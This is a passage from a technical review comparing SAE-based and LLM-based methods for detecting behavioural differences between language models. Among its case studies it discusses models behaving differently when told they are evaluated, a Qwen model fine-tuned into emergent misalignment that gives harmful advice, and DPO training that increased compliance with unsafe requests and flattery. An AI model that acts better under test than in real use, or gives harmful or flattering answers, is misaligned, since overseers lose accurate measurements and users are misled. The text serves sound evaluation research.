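LLaVA-Next's developers built it by further training Vicuna-7B to work with images. Jiang and colleagues report that LLaVA-Next produced "nonsensical artifacts" such as "nobody" or "everybody" more often than Vicuna-7B, by 8.6 percentage points, and sarcastic language more often by 5 points. In their example, a user asks for sexual talk, and LLaVA-Next declines as "a responsible AI" and then adds, without a capital letter, "nobody likes a dirty talker".

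The full list of hypotheses has different figures:

| What LLaVA-Next does more often than Vicuna | Difference (points) |
|---|---|
| Appeals to common knowledge or implies that everybody agrees | +15.9 |
| Sounds dismissive or sarcastic | +5.1 |
| Adds disclaimers about individual differences or subjective opinions | +1.4 |
| Contains corrupted or non-Latin characters | +1.3 |

The two figures for sarcasm agree after rounding, but the figure of 8.6 points doesn't match any in the list. The first hypothesis is the closest, but it describes a way of arguing and doesn't mention stray words. The language model writing the hypotheses probably turned latents for "nobody" and "everybody" into a statement about consensus. The judge could then count any appeal to what people generally think, including sensible ones such as "everybody needs sleep". The smaller figure may come from a narrower wording.

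The 15.9 points therefore shouldn't be read as the rate at which LLaVA-Next inserts odd words. Searching the responses for the two words and reading the matches would give that rate. It would also show how much the first two hypotheses overlap, since the remark about dirty talkers both claims a consensus and sounds dismissive.

Chance is unlikely to explain the two larger differences. The last two are only 14 and 13 responses out of 1,000. Thirteen extra responses with corrupted characters would be good evidence of a real difference if Vicuna produced none, but weak if it produced a hundred.

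Jiang and colleagues also ran LLM-based methods for comparison, and the resulting hypotheses suggest similar differences. The same judge rated LLaVA-Next as more informal or opinionated (by 7.0 points) and more prone to flawed reasoning or misreading problems (by 5.3 points). The judge didn't see the prompts, so its verdicts on misreading deserve little weight. Together, the results still suggest that image training made LLaVA-Next a slightly worse chatbot. The fine-tuned Gemma model described earlier had similar side effects.

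The cause is unknown. The image data might have contained careless text, or the training might have weakened what Vicuna had learned about polite conversation. The cause could also be the prompt format rather than the training, because chat models expect a particular format and an error in it can produce stray words. Checking the format is easy and should come before any theory about the training data.

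### A line about evaluation or deployment

In the system-prompt experiment, telling Gemini 2.5 Flash that it was being evaluated or deployed in production made it explain more in its answers to coding problems. For example, when told it was being evaluated, it began its answer to a problem about a game of truth and dare with "The problem describes" and then set out what "we are given".

Responses with the evaluation line differed from those without a system prompt by 13.0 to 23.4 points, and responses with the deployment line differed by 13.0 to 18.2 points. With 2,000 responses in each condition, the standard error is at most 1.6 points, so these differences are too large to be due to chance.

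One might conclude that Gemini knew it was being tested and tried to make a good impression. The results for the deployment line make this doubtful, because they are so similar:

| What becomes more common | Evaluation line | Deployment line | Source of the hypotheses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step breakdown of the problem | +22.3 | +18.2 | SAE |
| Structured explanation before the code | +20.0 | +17.7 | LLM, clustered |
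| Worked examples that trace the algorithm | +11.1 | +10.2 | LLM, summarized |
| Incomplete code or solution | +12.6 | +12.5 | LLM, summarized |

The hypotheses in each row differ slightly in wording, so gaps of a few points between the columns mean little. Much of the effect probably comes from something the two lines share. Both are system prompts that address the model as "you" and could suggest that the answer matters. Gemini may also treat a bare coding problem as a request for code alone and write more prose whenever it receives a system prompt.

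Jiang and colleagues compared each line only with having no system prompt. Four further comparisons would separate the explanations:

| Comparison | What a difference would show |
|---|---|
| No system prompt, sampled twice | How much the responses vary by chance |
| A neutral line, such as "[You are answering in English]", against none | The effect of adding any line |
| The evaluation line against neutral lines | The effect of mentioning evaluation |
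| The evaluation line against the deployment line | Whether Gemini responds differently to testing and real use |

Each kind of line should have several wordings, because a single neutral sentence might have its own effect. For a property found in about half of the responses, 2,000 prompts give an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 4.4 percentage points between two lines (author's arithmetic, assuming independent responses).

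If the evaluation line does have its own effect, the explanation could still be harmless. People who know they are being graded tend to show their work, and a model trained on human text may associate the word "evaluated" with that style.

The experiment also differs from the situation that worries safety researchers, in which a model detects a test without being told and behaves better than it would in real use. Here the line identified the prompt as a test. The problems came from a benchmark and looked like test questions in all three conditions, so Gemini could have detected the test even without the line. A study of the safety concern would leave out the line and vary how much the prompts resemble a test. It would also need to measure behavior with consequences, such as whether the model helps with a harmful request.

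Longer explanations don't necessarily make answers better. According to one LLM-based hypothesis, the evaluation line led to a more accurate understanding of the problem and to correct programs, with a difference of 3.7 points. But the judge saw only the response, not the problem, and didn't run the code. The benchmark comes with test cases, so an investigator could run the programs and count how many pass. Fewer might pass with either line, since incomplete code became more common. The explanations may have used up the available length.

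### Five generations of OpenAI models

The OpenAI comparison covers GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5. From the latents that became more frequent with every release, Jiang and colleagues derived four trends:

- nuanced explanations that mention trade-offs, conditions or criticisms
- tailored advice or offers of further personal help after the main answer
- layouts that resemble organized lists
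- hyphenated compound words with a technical or conceptual meaning

In the judge's verdicts, the first of these increases with each generation. The offers of help began more suddenly, with GPT-4.1. In a typical offer, the model invites the user to name a detail it could explore further.

The way Jiang and colleagues selected latents favors gradual change. When a habit is equally rare in the first three models, then becomes more common in GPT-4.1 and again in GPT-5, its latent passes the filter only if the first three frequencies happen to be in rising order. The probability of that is about one in six (author's arithmetic, ignoring ties), so the filter would exclude most habits that start suddenly. The offers of help may be one of several such changes.

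All four trends could partly reflect response length. If the newer models write longer answers, they have more room for trade-offs, lists and hyphenated words. Comparing only responses of similar length would test this, as would counting compound words per thousand words. The offers of help are harder to explain this way, since short answers can end with an offer as easily as long ones can.

Jiang and colleagues tested the role-play hypothesis on the 185 new prompts written by GPT-4o, not only on the responses that had suggested it. They found that the models increasingly described settings and objects as if they were alive, and GPT-5 did so almost every time. A rate measured on 185 responses is uncertain by at most about 7 percentage points in either direction, so the result for GPT-5 is solid, but a small difference between two neighboring versions could be chance.

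Two features of this test could make the habit look more common than it is. GPT-4o was instructed to write prompts that encourage "immersive storytelling", which naturally invite vivid description. The label behind the hypothesis is also broad, covering present-tense descriptions in which objects project light, sound or motion, so a judge might accept ordinary English such as "the lantern throws a glow across the wall". Neither feature explains the rise, because every model answered the same prompts and the same judge assessed the responses.

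The change may not be specific to role-play. Newer models may write more figuratively in all fiction. Asking all five models for short stories without role-play, and for plain descriptions of a room, would show how widely the change applies.

The comparison doesn't show what caused these trends, and Jiang and colleagues say only that such changes may or may not have been intentional.

### A revision of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite

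Google's September 2025 preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite formats its answers more heavily than the stable version. The direct count described earlier confirmed this. Tables rose from under 1% to about 14% of responses, and equations roughly doubled. Kempf and colleagues describe the differences as previously undocumented.

The SAE-based and LLM-based methods found much the same shift but worded it differently. These are their hypotheses with the results on the 500 held-out prompts, where the last column follows from the identity given earlier (author's arithmetic):

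| Method | Hypothesis, shortened | Frequency | Accuracy | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLM | The preview presents information in tables for readability, comparison and clarity | 11.4% | 96.5% | 10.6 |
| SAE | The preview uses more pipe and hyphen characters to draw tables | 9.2% | 95.7% | 8.4 |
| LLM | The preview structures responses with clear formatting, headings and sections | 87.4% | 70.0% | 35.0 |
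| SAE | The preview uses more section headers and bulleted or numbered lists | 72.4% | 78.7% | 41.6 |
| SAE | The preview uses more mathematical symbols, units and technical formatting | 18.8% | 78.7% | 10.8 |
| LLM | The stable version prefers continuous, narrative presentation | 15.6% | 84.6% | 10.8 |

The more abstract LLM-based wording is harder to check and can add a claim that nobody tested. For example, counting the tables in the answers can confirm that the preview uses more of them, but not that they make the answers clearer.

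For headings and lists, the more concrete wording also led to a larger difference. The judge applied the SAE-based hypothesis to fewer pairs but picked the preview more consistently. Naming visible signs such as header symbols may leave the judge less to guess than a phrase like "clear formatting". One pair of hypotheses can't establish this, especially since the SAE-based one also mentions lists.

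The SAE has a clearer advantage on mathematical notation. It found the increase explicitly, while the LLM-based method only implied it through hypotheses about advanced formatting that the stable version lacked. However, the LLM-based method noticed the stable version's narrative style. This may reflect the same difference as the preview's headings and lists, since a response divided into sections has less continuous prose.

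The judge found a much larger difference in headings and lists than in tables and equations, which are easy to count. Searching for lines that begin with a header symbol or a bullet would confirm the size of the difference in headings and lists.

Kempf and colleagues also found the shift in single tokens. They took a response by one of the models, fed it to both, and looked for places where the models' predictions of the next token disagreed most, relative to how uncertain each model was. Each model then continued the text 20 times from each of these places. In a reply to a request for an anniversary message, the preview introduced the next option with a header symbol all 20 times, and the stable version used bold text all 20 times. Both models were continuing identical text, so differences earlier in the answer can't explain the preview's headings there. These examples come from the points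 of greatest disagreement, so they don't show how common such differences are.

In another example, a least-squares problem, the preview put a formula on its own line between double dollar signs, while the stable version put it within the text between single dollar signs. A search for only double signs would count more equations in the preview even if both versions wrote the same formulas, so a recount of equations should include both forms.

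Most differences between the two releases were less clear-cut than the difference in tables. Hypotheses from the SAE-based method were 72.3% accurate on average, and those from the LLM-based method 63.4%, compared with more than 87% for both methods on the fine-tuned Qwen and Gemma models. A new release of a commercial model apparently changes behavior less, or less consistently, than fine-tuning a small model on a narrow task.

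### From a difference to its cause

Comparing a model's text before and after a change doesn't show which part of the change caused a difference. Google may have trained the preview on new data, changed how it rewards good answers, or adjusted the software that runs the model, and any of these could have led to more tables. Even when researchers make a single change themselves, as with the Qwen model trained on risky financial advice, they may not know which examples caused the new behavior.

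Jiang and colleagues examined the training data of Tulu-3, a version of Llama 3.1 8B whose fine-tuning data are public. They used an SAE to tag 10,000 training examples and searched for concepts in the prompts that occurred together with unrelated concepts in the responses. Latents for mathematics, lists and LaTeX in the prompts occurred together with a latent for hope in the responses, because many answers to mathematics problems contained the phrase "I hope it is correct". The model that generated these answers had been instructed to include the phrase as part of the answer format.

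Jiang and colleagues then wrote new prompts that varied the features associated with the phrase. Tulu-3 had learned to use the phrase especially when a problem had several parts and involved a character, even if the problem was about programming. Meta's chat version of Llama 3.1 8B never used it. The training data is a convincing cause because the phrase is odd and its triggers match the data, although they didn't retrain the model without those examples.

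In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) use training data to predict how a model will change, then train it and compare the result with the prediction. They study direct preference optimization (DPO), a late stage of training in which a model learns, from pairs of responses to the same prompt, to make the preferred response more likely than the rejected one. Their data come from Dolci, an open dataset.

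Their method has the same basic idea as comparing two models, with preferred and rejected responses in place of model A and model B. They group related latents, so that a habit spread over many latents counts as one concept. They also group response pairs that are about similar things. For pair $i$ and latent $g$, let $c_{i,g}$ be how often the latent switches on in the preferred response and $r_{i,g}$ how often it does in the rejected one. With a small threshold $\tau$, they compute

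$$b_{i,g}=\mathbf{1}\{c_{i,g}>\tau\}-\mathbf{1}\{r_{i,g}>\tau\}$$

This is 1 if only the preferred response has the concept, −1 if only the rejected one does, and 0 otherwise. Averaging over the latents in a group $m$ gives a score $u_{i,m}$ for each pair. The signal for that concept in a set $B$ of similar pairs is

$$\Delta=\operatorname{mean}_{i\in B}(u_{i,m})-\operatorname{mean}_{i\notin B}(u_{i,m})$$

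The average outside $B$ is subtracted because preferred responses may be longer in general and so activate more latents. Suppose $B$ consists of 100 pairs about medical advice. In 30 of them, the latent for disclaimers is on only in the preferred response, and in 10 it is on only in the rejected one, which gives an average of 0.20. If the average in all other pairs is 0.05, the signal is 0.15, and training on the data probably teaches the model to add disclaimers to medical advice in particular.

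To test their predictions, Bhalla and colleagues trained a version of Llama 3.1 8B with DPO and compared its responses before and after. The predicted changes across the dataset accounted for about 90% of the variation in the observed changes ($R^2=0.9$). Predictions about particular kinds of prompt were less accurate ($R^2=0.58$). Many of those kinds make up only about 0.1% of the data, which may be too little to change the model noticeably.

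The high figure calls for caution because the same kind of SAE latent supplied both the prediction and the measurement, and the test prompts came from the training dataset. If a latent labeled "disclaimers" actually responds to long sentences, the prediction could still come true even though the description is wrong. Standard safety tests provide more persuasive evidence because they don't rely on the SAE. The data contained examples whose preferred response complied with an unsafe request, and the model scored worse on these tests after DPO.

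To check whether a particular signal in the data caused a change, which a correlation can't prove, Bhalla and colleagues altered the signal and trained again. In a first test, they rewrote the responses to 5% of the prompts to show an artificial trait, such as bringing up goblins. The model trained on the goblin responses mentioned goblins in half of its answers to a set of test questions.

They then turned to formatting that the model had learned from the original data, including bold text, tables and emoji. One method was to remove the relevant tokens from the training signal. Another was to subtract a penalty from the reward:

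$$r'(x,y)=r(x,y)-\lambda\,s(x,y)$$

Here $r$ is the original reward for response $y$ to prompt $x$, $s$ measures how strongly the response shows the unwanted property, and $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty. With a suitable way of detecting the property, both methods brought the formatting back close to its level before DPO. They usually reduced accuracy on general tests only slightly. Bhalla and colleagues measured the formatting by searching the text, so the formatting result doesn't depend on a judge.

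Targeting one kind of formatting often reduced the others too. A classifier trained to detect bold text could detect heavy formatting in general. SAE latents were more selective, but they also reduced the targeted formatting less. Tables and headings may therefore spread together because training rewards a general style. The changes in Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite could have such a common cause, though comparing its responses can't show this.

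Retraining can also show that suspected data did not cause a change, or was only part of the cause. Bhalla and colleagues found that DPO made their model more willing to write questionable fan fiction. When they removed the matching examples from the preference data and retrained, the model still became more willing to write it. They then found a much larger group of similar examples in the data from an earlier training stage. They suggest that the model had already learned the behavior at that stage and that other, related examples in the preference data strengthened it.

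Flattery in answers about physics was also hard to remove. Of the four behaviors targeted, each tied to a particular kind of prompt, only the invention of web links for sensitive topics fell by a statistically significant amount. Such behaviors seem to depend on many parts of the data, so removing one signal leaves others that have a similar effect.

These tests require the training data and the ability to repeat the training. Google could use them to find out why its preview uses more tables. An outsider could train an open model on public preference data and see whether tables become more common, but that would identify only a possible cause of the change in Gemini.

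## Compared with language models that read the responses directly

An investigator can compare models without an SAE by giving their responses to a language model and asking how they differ. This LLM-based comparison needs no reader model or labels, so an SAE is worth using only if it finds more differences, finds them more reliably or costs less. Jiang and colleagues tried both approaches on the same responses and favor the SAE. Kempf and colleagues ran the same kind of test with other models and found the two approaches about equally good. Much of the disagreement comes from how each team set up its test.

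### How the LLM-based method works

Thousands of responses may not fit into one request, so the method handles them prompt by prompt. The version by Kempf and colleagues has four steps:

1. Gemini 2.5 Flash reads a prompt with both models' responses and lists the differences, noting which model shows each property more.
2. A program replaces the models' names with a placeholder, turns each listed difference into an embedding and clusters the embeddings.
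3. Gemini summarizes each cluster as one testable hypothesis.
4. The program counts how often the differences in a cluster named each model. The majority sets the hypothesis's direction, and a cluster drops out if its majority is below 65%.

The placeholder puts "Model A is more verbose" and "Model B is more verbose" into the same cluster, so they count against each other. If 150 of 200 such notes name model A, the hypothesis becomes "model A is more verbose".

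The 65% rule filters clusters by consistency, regardless of the size of the difference. Suppose Gemini notes a difference in verbosity on all 1,000 prompts and names model A on 600 of them. Model A leads by 20 percentage points, but the cluster is dropped because 60% is below the threshold. A cluster of 20 notes, 14 of them (70%) naming model A, passes with a lead of 0.8 points (author's arithmetic). The SAE-based method instead ranks latents by the size of the frequency difference, so it favors large differences over consistent ones.

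### Where the method comes from

Both teams adapted their LLM-based methods from *VibeCheck*, which uses "vibe" to mean any axis on which two responses can differ, such as formal to friendly. In the usual setting, GPT-4o reads 20 prompts with both models' responses, five prompts at a time, and proposes axes. Clustering and further requests to GPT-4o then reduce these to about ten.

Two other language models judge every pair of responses on each axis. They score a pair 1 if model A's response is higher on the axis, −1 if model B's is, and 0 if there is no clear difference. Each judge scores every pair twice, once in each order, and a verdict that changes with the order counts as 0. An axis is excluded if the judges agree too little or if its average score is below 0.05. That average equals the judge-verified difference for paired judging.

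Next, a simple classifier uses the scores to guess which model wrote which response, and GPT-4o looks for new axes in the pairs that the classifier got wrong. In a comparison of Llama 3 70B with GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, repeating this process raised the classifier's accuracy from about 69% after one round to 80% after three. The classifier was more accurate with a ready-made list of ten common axes (72%) than after a single round of searching.

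*VibeCheck* also compares its method's findings with people's. Earlier researchers had asked 200 annotators to describe how ChatGPT's answers differ from human ones, and summarized the results in ten points. The method recovered eight of them, though some matches are loose, such as pairing disclaimers about advice with a refusal to answer questions outside the model's knowledge. It missed the other two, that ChatGPT makes up facts and that people stray from the question more. *VibeCheck* suggests that GPT-4o may have overlooked these points because they concern weaknesses of GPT models.

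The later versions differ from the original in several ways:

| | *VibeCheck* | Jiang and colleagues | Kempf and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models compared at once | Two | Two or ten | Two |
| Prompts searched for differences | Usually 20 per round | All 1,000 or 2,000 | All 1,000 |
| How the differences are combined | Clustering, then merging by a language model | Summaries of 100 prompts at a time, or exactly ten clusters | As many clusters as the data suggest |
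| Further rounds on difficult pairs | Usually two | None | None |

Reading every prompt clearly helps find rare habits. If a difference appears in 1% of response pairs, a random sample of 60 will contain no example of it 55% of the time (author's arithmetic). However, neither team kept the further rounds. Those rounds may matter less once a model has read all the prompts, but nobody has checked, so both comparisons could understate what an LLM-based method can do.

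### The first comparison: known answers

Jiang and colleagues also gave both sets of texts to GPT-5 and asked for one sentence on the main difference between them. GPT-5 scored 0.90 on the film descriptions and 0.78 on the altered tones, compared with 0.75 and 0.80 for the SAE-based method.

The two methods tie on tones, since a half-point change on one of the 13 tones would shift the average by 0.04. GPT-5's lead on films is larger, but GPT-5 also did the scoring and may have given higher scores to its own way of describing a genre. The SAE had a different advantage, because Jiang and colleagues scored its top five latents but only one sentence from GPT-5.

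These tests are easy in one respect, because each has a single large difference that appears throughout one set of texts. They show that a language model can name such a difference at least as well as an SAE, but not which method is better at finding several differences, or one that appears in a few percent of responses.

### The first comparison: real differences

For the comparisons without known answers, Jiang and colleagues used two LLM-based methods, which differ only in how they combine the differences found on each prompt. One summarizes the differences in batches and merges the summaries. The other sorts them into ten clusters and writes a hypothesis for each cluster from the five differences nearest its center. All methods produced at most ten hypotheses per comparison, and the same judge checked them.

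Averaging the judge-verified differences of all valid hypotheses, meaning those above 1 percentage point, gives these figures (author's arithmetic, with the number of valid hypotheses in brackets):

| Comparison | SAE | LLM, summarized | LLM, clustered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-4 against nine others | 32.9 (4) | 10.7 (3) | 14.7 (5) |
| GPT-OSS-120B against nine others | 22.4 (4) | 7.1 (5) | 16.6 (5) |
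| Gemini 2.5 Pro against nine others | 26.1 (2) | 7.6 (1) | 13.1 (1) |
| LLaVA-Next against Vicuna | 5.9 (4) | 3.7 (6) | 3.3 (4) |
| Deployment line against none | 16.0 (5) | 11.9 (8) | 10.0 (10) |
| Evaluation line against none | 18.6 (6) | 8.5 (9) | 13.8 (9) |

The SAE has the highest average in every row, but the measure favors it because its hypotheses come from the latents with the largest frequency differences, and the score is also a frequency difference. The LLM-based methods don't count anything across all responses before writing their hypotheses. Reporting small but real differences also lowers a method's average. For the deployment line, the clustering method's best hypothesis has a difference of 17.7 points, almost the same as the SAE's 18.2. The clustering method's average is much lower because it also reports smaller differences, such as more complete documentation of functions,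 at 1.7 points.

Two other measures depend less on averages. The verification rate, the share of hypotheses that turned out valid, was higher for the SAE when one model was compared with nine others and about the same when only two sets of responses were compared. Coverage, the share of responses that at least one hypothesis sets apart from the rest, was also higher for the SAE in the comparison with nine models, but with two sets it was about the same and sometimes slightly worse.

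### Why many models are harder for a language model

Jiang and colleagues suggest that summaries and clusters lose information, and that it is hard to describe a difference briefly while keeping the description specific to one model out of ten. An SAE avoids this because its list of latents is fixed, which makes it easy to add up the same property over many responses.

Gemini's instructions point to another cause. For each prompt, Gemini looked for properties that only the target had, or that all the other models had and the target did not. If ten models each used an analogy in 10% of their responses, independently of one another, the target would be the only one to use an analogy on about 39 of 1,000 prompts. All nine others would practically never use one when the target didn't (author's arithmetic). Gemini would therefore note about 39 times that the target uses analogies and never the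 reverse, although all the models use them equally often. With only two models, there would be about 90 notes in each direction, and they would cancel out.

The clustering results fit this explanation at least partly. If each of the ten clusters produced one hypothesis, five were valid for Grok-4, five for GPT-OSS-120B and one for Gemini 2.5 Pro, compared with ten and nine for the two system-prompt lines. But only four were valid for LLaVA-Next, which was compared with just one other model, so the number of models can't fully explain the low counts. A possible remedy, which neither team tried, is to compare the target with each of the other models separately and keep only the differences found in all nine comparisons.

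### What each method found in the same responses

The lists overlap on some of the largest differences and diverge on others. These are the figures, in percentage points, for some of the main habits of the three target models. A dash means that the method reported no such habit:

| Habit | SAE | LLM, summarized | LLM, clustered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-4 closes with an invitation to continue | +46.3 | +17.7 | +46.1 |
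| GPT-OSS-120B uses tables | +38.1 | +7.7 | +34.6 |
| GPT-OSS-120B produces malformed characters | +35.4 | – | – |
| GPT-OSS-120B adds a summary headed "TL;DR" or similar | – | +16.6 | +16.8 |
| GPT-OSS-120B refuses curtly | – | +3.5 | +2.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro opens with an eager phrase | +50.9 | – | +13.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro uses extended analogies | – | +7.6 | – |

The finding that Grok-4 most often closes its responses with an invitation is solid, because two very different methods produced nearly the same number and the same runner-up, GPT-5. Both methods used the same judge, though, so their agreement doesn't rule out a mistake in judging.

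Some of the gaps are differences in wording. The summarizing method mentioned GPT-OSS-120B's tables in the same sentence as numbered sections and clear headings, which many models use, so the difference shrank to 7.7 points. Similarly, the SAE's more literal wording showed how common Gemini's habit of opening with "Of course!" and "Certainly!" was. The clustering method described those openings as conversational, engaging and often reassuring or appreciative, a description that a judge could also apply to other models' friendly first sentences.

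One would expect an SAE to catch malformed characters and a language model to overlook them. But only the LLM-based methods named the "TL;DR" summaries, even though the label is a fixed string of characters. The SAE's closest hypothesis, at 2.6 points, is about giving a short answer first. The SAE may lack a suitable latent, or the language model that condensed the latents may have merged it into this broader hypothesis. The habit is easy to confirm by searching the responses for "TL;DR".

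The LLM-based methods were also better at detecting what a response lacks. Both lists include GPT-OSS-120B's refusals without an explanation, and the summarizing method detected the incomplete code in Gemini's answers with either system-prompt line. A latent activates on something present in the text, so an SAE can detect a missing explanation only indirectly.

### Small patterns and repeated runs

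One argument for an SAE is that it gives the same tags every time it processes the same text, while a language model may report different things each time. *VibeCheck* acknowledges that repeated runs can produce different axes and results.

In a related experiment on rare patterns, Jiang and colleagues hid ten texts with an unusual combination of properties among 990 others. They searched for the combination with the Llama SAE and with a language model that received all 1,000 texts at once. The SAE recovered all four combinations they tried, but the language model's success depended on the order of the texts, even with its randomness turned off. *So What's the Vibe?* (Dunlap, 2026) reports that over ten shuffles, the language model found Croatian with emojis once, baseball rules in slang nine times, conservative economic opinions eight times and the academic tone of those opinions once.

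In a larger collection, the model searched ten batches of 1,000 texts for each combination. It succeeded in one of 40 batches overall when 0.2% of the texts had the combination, and in 19 of 40 when 1% did.

This is good evidence that a language model can miss rare patterns in a very long input. It is weaker evidence against the methods described above, which read one prompt at a time. Finding the patterns with the SAE was also somewhat easier because the researchers knew the hidden combinations and used keywords to pick out the matching pairs of latents. Someone without that knowledge would have had to recognize the pairs in a longer list.

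The SAE-based method also involves randomness, because a language model still relabels the latents and condenses them into hypotheses. Jiang and colleagues don't report how much the final list of hypotheses changes when these steps are repeated.

### What the methods cost

Jiang and colleagues counted the tokens that each method used to generate its hypotheses:

| Comparison | SAE | LLM, summarized | LLM, clustered | LLM-based total divided by SAE total |
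|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target models against nine others | 3.5 million | 25.3 million | 27.5 million | 7.2 and 7.9 |
| LLaVA-Next against Vicuna | 0.7 million | 1.7 million | 1.3 million | 2.4 and 1.9 |
| System-prompt lines against none | 7.4 million | 15.4 million | 13.3 million | 2.1 and 1.8 |

The last column (author's arithmetic) matches the paper's statement that LLM-based methods are two to eight times as expensive. But it compares token counts, and the price of a token depends on the model's size, who runs it, and whether the model reads or writes the token, since writing usually costs more. In the comparisons with nine other models, 2.4 million of the SAE method's 3.5 million tokens went through Llama 3.3 70B and the rest through Gemini 2.5 Flash, while nearly all of the LLM-based methods' tokens went through Gemini.

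The SAE's cost advantage depends on the price of a Llama token relative to the average Gemini token, and the break-even ratio varies by comparison. In the comparison with nine other models, the SAE stays cheaper than the summarizing method until a Llama token costs about ten times as much. For LLaVA-Next and the system-prompt lines, the clustering method becomes cheaper at ratios of only 1.9 and 1.7, respectively (author's arithmetic, ignoring the small cost of embeddings). Llama has the advantage that it only reads the responses and doesn't generate text. But because Goodfire's service has closed, an investigator needs hardware that can run a model with 70 billion parameters. For a single comparison of two models, that effort could easily outweigh the saving in tokens.

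The SAE method requires less processing mainly because it reuses existing tags. If each of ten models is the target once, with 1,000 responses per model, the reader processes 10,000 responses in total. An LLM-based method processes all 10,000 again for every target, for a total of 100,000. Adding an eleventh model and comparing it with the other ten requires the reader to process only the 1,000 new responses, while the LLM-based method must process all 11,000.

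However, reuse alone doesn't explain the ratios above 7. The reader's 2.4 million tokens average 240 for each of the 10,000 responses. Reading those responses once for each of three targets would take 7.2 million tokens, far fewer than 25 million. Instructions, lists of differences and summaries must make up some of the rest. Jiang and colleagues don't break the total down by step, so the ratio for another study is hard to predict.

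The table also leaves out the judge, which can use more tokens than the search. With ten hypotheses per target and one hypothesis per request, the judge reads each response ten times. At 240 tokens per response, that makes 72 million tokens for three targets, whichever method produced the hypotheses. The LLM-based methods would then use only about 1.3 times as many tokens as the SAE in total (author's arithmetic). Giving the judge several hypotheses per request, as Kempf and colleagues do, would reduce its token use, so the choice of search method would have a larger effect on the total.

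### The second comparison

Kempf and colleagues improved both methods. On the LLM-based side, they added the placeholder for names, the open number of clusters and the majority rule. On the SAE side, they gave the reader the prompt as well as the response. They then compared three pairs of models and tested the hypotheses on 500 new prompts. These are the average scores they report:

| Measure | Qwen and its fine-tuned version | Gemma and its fine-tuned version | Two releases of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite |
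|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Above 87% for both methods | Above 87% for both methods | LLM 63.4%, SAE 72.3% |
| Frequency | Similar | LLM 48.4%, SAE 61.4% | Similar |
| Interestingness (1 to 5) | LLM 2.24, SAE 2.71 | Similar | Similar |
| Abstraction level (1 to 5) | LLM higher | LLM 4.17, SAE 2.71 | LLM higher |

The consistent difference is in abstraction, where the LLM-based method's average scores are between 3.8 and 4.3 and the SAE's are between 2.4 and 3.5. The SAE's scores also vary more because its lists mix single symbols with descriptions of behavior.

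The SAE-based method was more accurate on the Gemini releases, the only pair of commercial models, possibly because they differed in formatting, which the SAE described concretely. The higher frequency on Gemma is less certain because it is based on only 15 hypotheses. The SAE-based method was set to produce 40, so more than half probably failed the first check on the original responses. The LLM-based method usually had a higher acceptance rate, by a large margin on Gemma.

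### The misaligned Qwen model

The fine-tuned Qwen model is the best test of whether either method would warn of a dangerous change. Its developers had trained Qwen-2.5-7B on risky financial advice to produce emergent misalignment, in which training on one narrow kind of bad behavior makes a model behave badly in other areas. Kempf and colleagues compared the fine-tuned model with the original on ordinary WildChat prompts, without looking specifically for harmful advice.

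Both methods found the fine-tuned model's harmful advice. The LLM-based hypothesis was that the model gives unethical, dangerous or harmful advice. It applied to 3.4% of the new response pairs and was right for all of them. The SAE-based hypothesis was that the model gives advice that is counterintuitive, potentially harmful or against common practice, often presented as a simplified or overconfident solution. It applied to 17.2% of the pairs and was right for 96.5% of those, or about 83 right and 3 wrong.

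The SAE-based wording has a much larger judge-verified difference than the LLM-based one, 16.0 points against 3.4 (author's arithmetic), but much of its lead may come from advice that is merely overconfident. The plainer LLM-based wording would be more useful for deciding whether to release the model, while the broader SAE-based wording would be a better starting point for finding every questionable response, though the matches would need sorting.

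Only the LLM-based method detected that the fine-tuned model's answers were much shorter, averaging 68 tokens compared with 496 for the original. This hypothesis applied to 82.6% of pairs and was accurate for 94.2% of those. The resulting judge-verified difference of 73 points is the largest among the Qwen examples that Kempf and colleagues list. The SAE-based method missed the difference in length for the reasons given earlier.

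An SAE can sometimes detect brevity indirectly. In the Gemma comparison, its hypothesis about shorter answers also mentioned the end-of-text marker, which suggests that the underlying latents respond to endings. That hypothesis applied to 32.7% of pairs, while the LLM-based hypothesis about length and lack of detail applied to 83.0%. This gap matters less in practice than its size suggests, because a simple token count also detects brevity.

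The LLM-based method also reported that the fine-tuned Qwen model makes up facts, with a frequency of 39.1% and an accuracy of 71.3%. The judge had only the prompt and the two responses, so it could recognize contradictions and implausible details but couldn't look anything up. The direction of the difference is credible, but the figures don't measure how often the model is wrong. The SAE-based hypothesis about pronouns and aggressive growth strategies, discussed earlier, shows a trace of the financial training data that doesn't appear in the LLM-based examples.

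### Why the verdicts differ

The two papers contradict each other less than their conclusions suggest. Jiang and colleagues found the SAE clearly better only when comparing ten models, and Kempf and colleagues never compared more than two. With two models, both teams found the methods roughly equal on most measures. The papers still disagree on one point, since Jiang and colleagues report larger average differences for the SAE even with two models.

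The choice of measure explains part of this, because each team's main measure resembles the selection rule of the method that did well in its study. Jiang and colleagues averaged the judge-verified difference, which favors a method that ranks by size. Kempf and colleagues reported frequency and accuracy separately, and accuracy favors a method that drops inconsistent clusters.

The number of hypotheses requested also affects the comparison. A limit of ten suits a method with a few large findings. Kempf and colleagues asked for 40 to match the length of the LLM-based list, so the SAE-based method had to use weaker latents or split its findings more finely, which probably lowered its acceptance rate.

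Missing prompts may have hurt both methods in the first study. The SAE's reader received only the responses, so it could miss the point of a short reply. The language model that listed differences received the prompts, but the judge didn't, which made a hypothesis such as "misinterprets problem statements" hard to confirm even if it was true. The LLM-based lists contain more claims of that kind than the SAE-based lists. In the second study, the reader, the language model and the judge all received the prompts.

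The better LLM-based method is the most obvious explanation, but the evidence for it is indirect. Kempf and colleagues changed the baseline, the SAE-based method, the prompts and the measures at the same time, and they didn't run the older baseline on their own data, so the two papers don't show how much each change contributed.

Kempf and colleagues are unlikely to have misunderstood the SAE-based method, since Neel Nanda is an author of both papers and they thank Nick Jiang for technical discussions. The team behind the first comparison also included a developer of the rival approach, Lisa Dunlap, who is the first author of *VibeCheck* and includes both methods in the same doctoral thesis. These overlaps make a careless baseline less likely, but they also mean that neither comparison is independent of the people who developed the SAE-based method.

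### Choosing between the methods, or using both

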